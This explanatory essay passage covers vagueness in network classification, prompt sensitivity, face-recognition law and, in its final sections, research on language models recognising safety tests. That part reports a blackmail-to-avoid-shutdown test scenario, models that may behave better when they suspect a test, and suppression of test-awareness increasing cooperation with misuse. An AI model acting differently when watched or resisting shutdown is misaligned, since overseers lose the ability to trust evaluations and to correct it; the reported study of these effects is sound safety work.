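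It is less clear why the degree should be p. A probability of 0.57 may mean that the network's evidence is weak, which is different from classifying the picture to degree 0.57. Some pictures are also hard to rank. A picture with a lot of rubble and no soldiers need not be more or less of a war zone than one with soldiers and little rubble.

Contextual theories hold that the boundary depends on the situation. A value of 0.57 might be enough to say "the network has classified it" when the agency is choosing pictures to check, but not when it is writing captions. Delia Graff Fara combined this idea with sharp boundaries. She held that the boundary moves with the speaker's interests and never lies between two similar things the speaker is comparing, because telling them apart would take more effort than it is worth. Critics reply that "classified" would still be vague even if one fixed the speaker,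 the purpose and the rest of the situation.

Raffman later proposed that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even in one context. One competent speaker may start saying "classified" at picture 650 and another at picture 800, and neither makes a mistake.

| Theory | Must "classified" have a sharp boundary? |
|---|---|
| Unknown boundary (Williamson) | Yes, although nobody can find it |
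| All ways of making it precise (Fine) | There is a first classified picture, but no fact about which it is |
| Degrees of truth | No, the truth of "classified" rises gradually |
| Context (Fara's version) | Yes, but it moves with the speaker's interests |
| Several stopping places (Raffman) | No, each permissible use stops somewhere, but none is binding |

Williamson could reply to the table's other rows that continuity is irrelevant. People's heights also vary continuously, and on his view "tall" still has a sharp boundary. If someone objects that usage is evenly divided over picture 700, he can answer that a statement is false whenever it is not true, so when usage supports neither side, it is false that the network has classified the picture.

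This reply works against anyone who argues that "classified" must be vague simply because the network is continuous. But it places the boundary in the word's meaning, so it gives no reason to expect a sudden change in the network, and nobody could find the boundary by examining activations. It is also harder to believe for "classified" than for "tall", because people began applying "classified" to networks only recently and use it in several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even supporters of the theory admit that it is counterintuitive.

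### What the network would answer if asked

Perhaps we can avoid the dispute by saying that an unforced network has classified an input as whatever it would answer if forced to choose. The network would then have classified picture 700 as a war zone, because 0.57 is more than half.

The proposal works only if the network would give a single answer, but experiments on real models show that the answer often depends on how one asks. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same 625 photographs with different lists of labels. When the list contained the photograph's official label and three random wrong ones, the model chose the official label 99.6% of the time. It did so 90.7% of the time when the three wrong labels were ones that another classifier tended to confuse with the official one, and 74.7% of the time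 when the list contained all 1,000 labels in the collection. For about a quarter of the photographs, the model chose the official label from the list with random wrong labels but not from the full list.

Part of the fall came from answers that were not on the list. On a larger set of photographs, GPT-4o gave such answers 5.3% of the time, despite instructions to choose from the list. The rate was 16.4% for photographs in which human annotators had found nothing that matched a label. For one photograph, the model answered "seagull", which was not on the list. The annotators, who had to use the list, had labelled the bird an albatross.

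Offering an option to abstain can also change a model's answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on logic questions whose answer was always "true" or "false". Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it about a third of the time. They chose an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular", almost as often when it replaced "Unknown". One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

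Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the questions on which the models had chosen it. The models answered about 66% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. If they could answer some questions and guessed the rest, a score of 66% means that they could answer about a third, so many of the abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty. The researchers' conclusion that the models could answer but chose not to is therefore only partly right. On multiple-choice questions with four ordinary options, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

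Wording can also change the answer. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three "decision models", which return a probability for each option in a list instead of writing text. One question was whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. The models gave a probability of at most 0.14 that a passage with Sharapova's date of birth "supports the answer", but between 0.52 and 0.96 that it "has information that answers part of the question". The two phrases differ in meaning, so the models were not necessarily inconsistent. But whether a model appears to have classified the passage as relevant depends on which phrase is used. *VAQUUM* (2025) tested vague words such as "few" and "many" and found that how closely vision-language models matched people's judgments of pictures also depended on the method of asking.

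Even the order of the options can decide the answer. Munot gave three models five identical copies of a correct option. Two of them, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers, depending on the dataset.

When a system samples its answer, the result depends on a setting called temperature, T, which divides the scores before softmax. The score for picture 700 is 0.3, so the chance of the answer "war zone" is σ(0.3/T). This is 95% at T = 0.1, 57% at T = 1 and 54% at T = 2. At T = 1, the system would answer "not a war zone" in 43% of runs.

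One could repair the proposal by requiring the answer to stay the same under all reasonable ways of asking. Picture 1,000 with a sensible list might pass, and picture 700 would probably be borderline. This requirement resembles Fine's theory, with ways of asking in place of ways of making a word precise. It has the same problem of higher-order vagueness, because "reasonable" is vague. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a list without "earthquake" is reasonable for a picture of rubble.

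Even a stable answer is evidence only that a model can classify an input, not that it had already done so before the question. A language model that has read an article about Kashmir could probably say whether the article mentions a river, would suit a child or contains more than 500 words, but it would be strange to conclude that the model had classified the article in all these ways while reading it. In most language models, a question that comes after the article doesn't change the article's activations, and the model may work out the answer only once it has the question.

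### Classifiers without "none of these"

Forced answers are least informative when no option fits. Suppose a network that can answer only "cat" or "dog" receives a picture of an aeroplane. If the scores are 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.98. If they are −10 and −14, the probability is the same, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so the output can't show that both were very low. As *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) points out, the probabilities have to add up to one even when no known class is a good match.

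Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs should not be expected to notice unfamiliar inputs. It has learned only the features that separate cats from dogs, and an aeroplane may happen to have some of them. Doubt about which label fits is also different from doubt about whether any label fits, because a network can be unsure about something familiar, such as an animal that could be either a cat or a dog.

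The activations may not help either. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, so an observer who had labelled the region "cat" would have found many dogs in it. A method that flags inputs whose activations lie far from those of the known classes scored 0.537 at telling dogs from those classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

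In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on ten kinds of plankton from the Baltic Sea, then gave it images of other organisms, bubbles and fibres. Its confidence averaged 0.71 on these images and was above 0.90 for 28% of them. It tended to assign particular unknown kinds to particular known classes, so a biologist using it to count plankton might infer a bloom of a species that was not there.

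The obvious remedy is to let the system reject an image when its confidence is low, but this requires another threshold. When Chen and colleagues set it to reject 95% of the unknown images, the system also rejected many plankton that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

Adding "none of the above" to the list can work well for one task and badly for another. When Munot gave the decision models lists with no correct option, two of them always answered anyway, and OpenAI's model refused some lists. The average confidence in the chosen option ranged from 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the model and dataset. When "none of the above" was added, the models chose it for 93% to 100% of lists whose other options were random, and for 79% to 88% of lists of passages that were related to a question but did not help to answer it. They chose it for only 7% to 37% of human rights cases in which the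 court had found no violation and the other options were ten plausible articles of law.

Other models rarely choose "None of the Above". In one test in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was right only 3.2% of the time when that option was available, and usually picked a well-known name instead. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that models answering questions about videos mostly gave the option a probability close to zero, even when no other option was correct. Ling and colleagues' models, by contrast, abstained too readily, though on different tasks. Together, the studies suggest that neither a named answer nor an abstention reliably shows how a model interpreted its input.

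The scene network has no third option, so "not a war zone" covers beaches, weddings and blank screens. A low p for a blank screen does not mean the network has recognised a peaceful place.

### Is there a question left?

Suppose we know all of a network's activations for picture 700, how its later layers respond to them, and what it would answer for every list of options and every wording of the question. We may still want to ask whether it really classified the picture as a war zone. In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such a question may come only from how the questioner's mind works.

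His example is a factory that sorts blue, furry eggs called "bleggs" from smooth red cubes called "rubes". Bleggs usually glow in the dark and contain the metal vanadium, while rubes contain palladium. He compares two simple networks that could learn these patterns. In one, each unit stands for an observable property, such as colour or shape, and every unit connects to every other. In the other, the property units connect only to a central unit that stands for "blegg". A blue, egg-shaped object activates the central unit, which then predicts that the object will glow.

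Once every property is known, the first network has no units left to determine, but the second still has a central unit that can be more or less active. Yudkowsky thinks human brains are more like the second network, and that from the inside the central unit feels like a further question, "But is it really a blegg?" He gives the same explanation for why people still argue about whether the word "planet" applies to Pluto when its orbit, shape and mass are known.

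On this view, someone who keeps asking whether the network "really" classified picture 700 may be noticing only that their own concept of classifying has not settled. This plausibly explains why we expect a sharp answer, but the two small networks are illustrations, and Yudkowsky offers no evidence that brains have such a unit. Explaining why a question feels open does not prove that it has no answer. Williamson could accept this entire account of the brain and still hold that the word has a boundary.

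A more practical objection is that we seldom know every property of a thing, and we can use its category to predict the ones we don't know. About 2% of the blue eggs in the factory contain palladium. A worker who asks "Is it a blegg?" before opening one may be asking which metal is inside, and that question has a real answer. "Is this street in a war zone?" works in the same way. Two streets may look identical in photographs, but only one may have unexploded shells under the rubble, or fighting that could start again tonight. The question is therefore still meaningful even if we know every detail of the picture.

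Yudkowsky can agree with this, since he calls such questions "disguised queries" about something else. His argument covers only cases where nothing else is left to find out, and claims about large networks are rarely like that. A researcher who asks whether a model has classified a text as being about a political dispute may want to know whether the model will treat a new text on fishing quotas the same way, or whether changing one state would change its answer. Experiments can settle both questions. But if two researchers agree on all such predictions for picture 700 and still disagree about whether the network classified it, no experiment on the network could show which of them is right.

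## Face recognition in privacy law and test recognition in language models

Researchers can leave open whether the scene network classified picture 700. But a judge may have to decide whether a company has identified someone from a photograph, and a developer may need to know whether a language model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

### From a face to a match

A face recognition system finds a face in a photograph, then crops, centres and scales it. A network turns the result into a list of numbers called the face vector. Engineers train the network so that vectors from photographs of the same person are close together and vectors from photographs of different people are far apart. The network doesn't need a unit for any particular person, like CLIP's unit for Donald Trump, and it works for people who were not in its training data.

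Many systems compare two vectors a and b by the angle between them:

similarity = (a1b1 + a2b2 + …) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a. If each face is represented by only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.96, −0.28) have a similarity of 0.35. The operator chooses the minimum similarity at which two photographs count as a match.

Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* explains the two error rates that NIST, the US standards institute, measures. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between pictures of the same person that it wrongly rejects. For example, five pairs of pictures of the same person might score 0.95, 0.90, 0.82, 0.74 and 0.60, and five pairs of different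 people might score 0.78, 0.65, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Threshold | Missed matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Real systems make far fewer errors, but their operators face the same trade-off. Accuracy also depends on the pictures. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, in NIST's March 2026 update, a new algorithm from the company ROC had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate for pairs of police mugshots and the fifth-lowest for pairs of border photographs.

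The more stored faces a system searches, the more likely it is to produce a false match. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, and the errors are independent, a search through a million strangers has a 63% chance of producing at least one, compared with 0.03% for a search through 300.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), a report on airports, labels searches with a threshold above zero "Identification" and those with a threshold of zero "Investigation". With a threshold of zero, the system lists the closest faces however weak the resemblance, and a person has to judge them. The system cannot report that nobody matches, so the list can contain plausible candidates even when the person in the photograph is not in the database.

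People can treat a candidate as an identification anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face misidentification by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant.

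### Zellmer v. Meta

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. He sued Facebook's owner, Meta, under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect a "biometric identifier". The Act's list of identifiers includes scans of face geometry but not photographs. The case therefore raised the question of whether a system that computes someone's face vector has already identified them.

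Judge Nelson's opinion for a federal appeals court in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) describes how Facebook suggested names for people in photographs. Its software computed a vector, which the company called a face signature, for each face it managed to align. Only users had stored "face templates", and the software compared the signature only with the templates of the uploader's friends who had turned on face recognition. It then deleted the signature immediately, whether or not it found a match.

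A lower court had ruled for Meta because it thought the company could not possibly ask every stranger for consent. The appeals court also ruled for Meta, but on a different ground. It rejected the lower court's reason because the Act protects any "person", not only customers. Nelson reasoned that an identifier must be able to identify someone, so the Act does not cover a scan of face geometry that cannot. A Facebook manager had stated that nobody could work back from a signature to a face and that non-users stayed anonymous to the company. Zellmer replied that signatures can predict age and gender. Nelson answered that gender rules out only about half the population, and that even age and gender together do not identify one person.

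This is close to asking whether information is usable, the middle of the three levels that Baker and colleagues distinguish. Age and gender are information about Zellmer, but the court did not think they were enough. Actual use is not necessary either. Nelson relied on an earlier Illinois case against Apple, in which the court held that the Act covers face scans that could identify someone, even if the company never uses them to do so.

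The software could match a user's signature to a template without reconstructing the user's face, which weakens the argument about working back to a face. If Facebook had held a template of Zellmer, it might well have been able to identify him from the same numbers. Whether a signature can identify someone therefore depends on what else its holder has, and the court found no evidence that Facebook had anything it could use to identify Zellmer.

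The court did not decide whether a company "collects" a signature that it deletes almost immediately. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, notes that this federal court is not usually the leading authority on an Illinois statute, and that disagreement among other courts could lead a higher court to take up the question.

### Definitions in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and that "allow or confirm" the person's unique identification. This definition again depends on whether the data can be used to identify someone. However, the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data apply to biometric data only when someone processes them in order to identify a person uniquely. This condition is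 closer to a test of actual use, although it depends on the purpose of the processing and not on whether the identification succeeds.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves unique identification out of its definition of biometric data, so the definition comes closer to covering mere information. The data must still be personal, which means relating to an identified or identifiable person. For "biometric identification", the Act requires a system to recognise human features automatically to establish someone's identity by comparing their data with data in a database, so a vector alone is not enough.

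Under the EU's AI Act, a "biometric categorisation system" is one that assigns people to categories based on their biometric data, unless it is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that categorise individuals in this way to infer their race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, among other things. European Commission guidelines published that month explain that categorising someone means assigning them to a group rather than establishing who they are.

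| Rule | What it requires | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, as Nelson reads it | The data can identify a person | Usability |
| GDPR, definition of biometric data | The data allow or confirm unique identification | Usability |
| GDPR, stricter rules | Someone processes the data in order to identify a person | Use |
| AI Act, definition of biometric data | Personal data come from technical processing of bodily or behavioural characteristics | Information |
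| AI Act, identification and categorisation | The system's purpose is to establish an identity or assign a category | Output |

Suppose a shop's camera computes a vector for each visitor and uses it only to assign them to an age group. The system may be categorising visitors under the AI Act, but it is not identifying them, because it does not compare their vectors with anyone else's.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data may be personal for an organisation that can trace them to individuals but not for a recipient that cannot. The data in that case were written comments, but the reasoning could also apply to faces. A stranger's face vector might be personal data for a company with a matching database but not for one that cannot find out who the stranger is. Identifiability would then depend on the observer, although what an observer can do is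 still a matter of fact.

### Language models that may recognise tests

Developers test language models in invented situations to find out whether the models would do harm. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would with real users. Some models' written reasoning includes suspicions that the situation is a test, but a model may have recognised the test even if its reasoning does not mention it.

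*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two of Anthropic's models. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 detected 45.5% of the tests and the earlier Opus 4.5 detected 12.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But a model may work out the answer only once someone asks, as with questions about the Kashmir article.

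Anthropic's researchers therefore tried to read the suspicion from activations during the interaction itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that turns activations into text and back:

1. A modified copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives the activations for one token and writes a short description.
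2. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a list of activations.
3. A training program rewards the verbaliser when this list is close to the original one, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

They measure success as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average)

If the two errors are 3 and 10, the score is 0.7. The versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A high score does not require readable text, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from its initial style.

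In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run it declined, and it expressed no suspicion in its reasoning that it was being tested. But the verbaliser's output for that run included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. A grading model checked whether each description referred to a test, and the whole transcript counted as "aware" if any of them did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

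The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real programming work, both about designing tests. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate level of noise. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never stated that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for a general audience, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions in programming, 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and less than 1% for real conversations on Claude's website.

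These rates depend on the rule that one description is enough to count a transcript as aware. If each description had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, false alarms alone would mark 4.9% of transcripts as aware with 50 descriptions and 9.5% with 100. The method can also miss a suspicion. On the blackmail test it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because a random sample of 50 tokens often missed the short passage where the model expressed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions.

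### Do the descriptions show a belief?

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings changed when such a belief should change. They compared tests with real use, and they added to the activations a direction derived from prompts about testing. On all six tests they tried, the readings rose when they added this direction and fell when they subtracted it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. The readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

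In their independent critique *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but object that a state for "this prompt looks artificial" would differ in the same way. The training does not settle which state it is, because a description only has to help the reconstructor find the right activations. "Words of apology, because the model wants to soften bad news" might do that through its first three words, even if the rest were false.

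A verbaliser may also recover the input text from the activations and then make its own inferences from that text, as *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) suggests for earlier methods of this kind. If so, a description that mentions a test might reflect only what the verbaliser inferred from an artificial prompt.

Researchers have tested whether verbalisers merely copy the text by using models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in twelve such models, on which the verbalisers had not been trained. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fed a verbaliser the difference between such a model's activations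 and those of the original model, and recovered most of the secret words. The verbalisers are therefore unlikely to have merely copied the text, though the hints may have helped them guess the words.

Descriptions are less informative about causes. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave an AI agent a transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Access to the descriptions did not improve the agent's predictions. For the changes that did alter behaviour, the descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a similar task, judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this task stopped improving early in training. Even an accurate description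 of a suspicion may therefore not show whether the suspicion affected what the model did.

### A model that marks its tests

A model's activations when it processes a text that discusses tests may resemble its activations when it believes it is being tested. An experiment by Donnelly and colleagues helps to distinguish the two cases. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. They then trained it to keep using the sign but to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The table shows how often the sign appeared when a system prompt identified the model as a member of this family, with or without a further statement.

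| Material | No further statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

A prompt that denies a test still mentions one, so if the sign had depended only on the topic, it should have remained after the denial. The exam questions were also the same in every column, so their format alone cannot explain the sign.

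Without a statement, however, the model rarely marked harmful requests, although these also came from a test. The sign tended to appear where the original model had commented on an exam-like question, but not where it had suspected the purpose of a request. Without a statement, then, the model was mostly recognising exam questions rather than tests in general.

Because the sign shows which prompts the model treated as tests, Donnelly and colleagues could check other methods against it. They tried ten probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words, and "activation oracles", which are models trained to answer questions about activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best version of each method had a median score of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively across four sets of prompts, and none was reliable on all four. They did not test natural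 language autoencoders, which might do better, but it would take a similar check to show that.

### Changing the state and watching behaviour

Donnelly and colleagues also changed the activations. Adding a direction for "test" in six layers raised the share of harmful requests with the sign from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.2%. Yet the same direction had a median score of only 0.49 as a probe, so a direction can change what a model does without being a good way to find out what the model has recognised. The reverse was true of the robot's progress through its task, which a probe could read but not steer.

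Developers care about how a model behaves, and an internal sign that it recognises a test is harmless in itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator. Suppression had little effect on other tests, possibly because there was little awareness to suppress. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later analysed nine tests from the same audit and found that readings of this awareness were near zero on six of them before any suppression.

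The increase supports the claim that the model used the state, just as steering refusals supported the claim that Gemma used its features for known and unknown names. But it does not establish that the state is a belief about being in a test. Anthropic's own alternative explanation is that checking whether a request is a test is part of how the model recognises misuse. Suppressing the state would then also make the model worse at spotting harmful requests from real users, and the increase would not mean that the model behaves better only when someone is testing it. This explanation would gain support if suppressing the state also increased misuse in realistic conversations where the readings were low from the start.

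Results for other models are mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing written reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. In experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem, steering shifted different models' behaviour in different directions. A developer therefore cannot infer from how suspicion affects one model's behaviour how it would affect another's.

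### Decisions and predictions

A legislature can decide that computing a face vector counts as processing biometric data, even if the vector never affects anyone. It may have good reason to regulate this early, since a company that keeps a stranger's vector can identify that person later if it obtains a named photograph. A court also has to rule that Meta either broke the Act or did not, even though the connection between a face signature and a person's identity is a matter of degree. People can criticise a legal line as unwise or unfair, but no measurement of the network could prove it false.

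The rule that one description out of 50 makes a transcript "aware" is also a chosen cutoff, and choosing it does not make it useful for predicting how a model will treat real users. To predict that, developers need a state that changes when the model has reason to think its situation is real, and that changes the model's behaviour when suppressed. Opus 4.6 may meet this standard for cooperation with misuse and fail it for other behaviour, so a single verdict on the whole model would be misleading. If researchers really have removed the model's suspicion that it is being tested and it still behaves the same way on a test, that suspicion is no reason to distrust the result.
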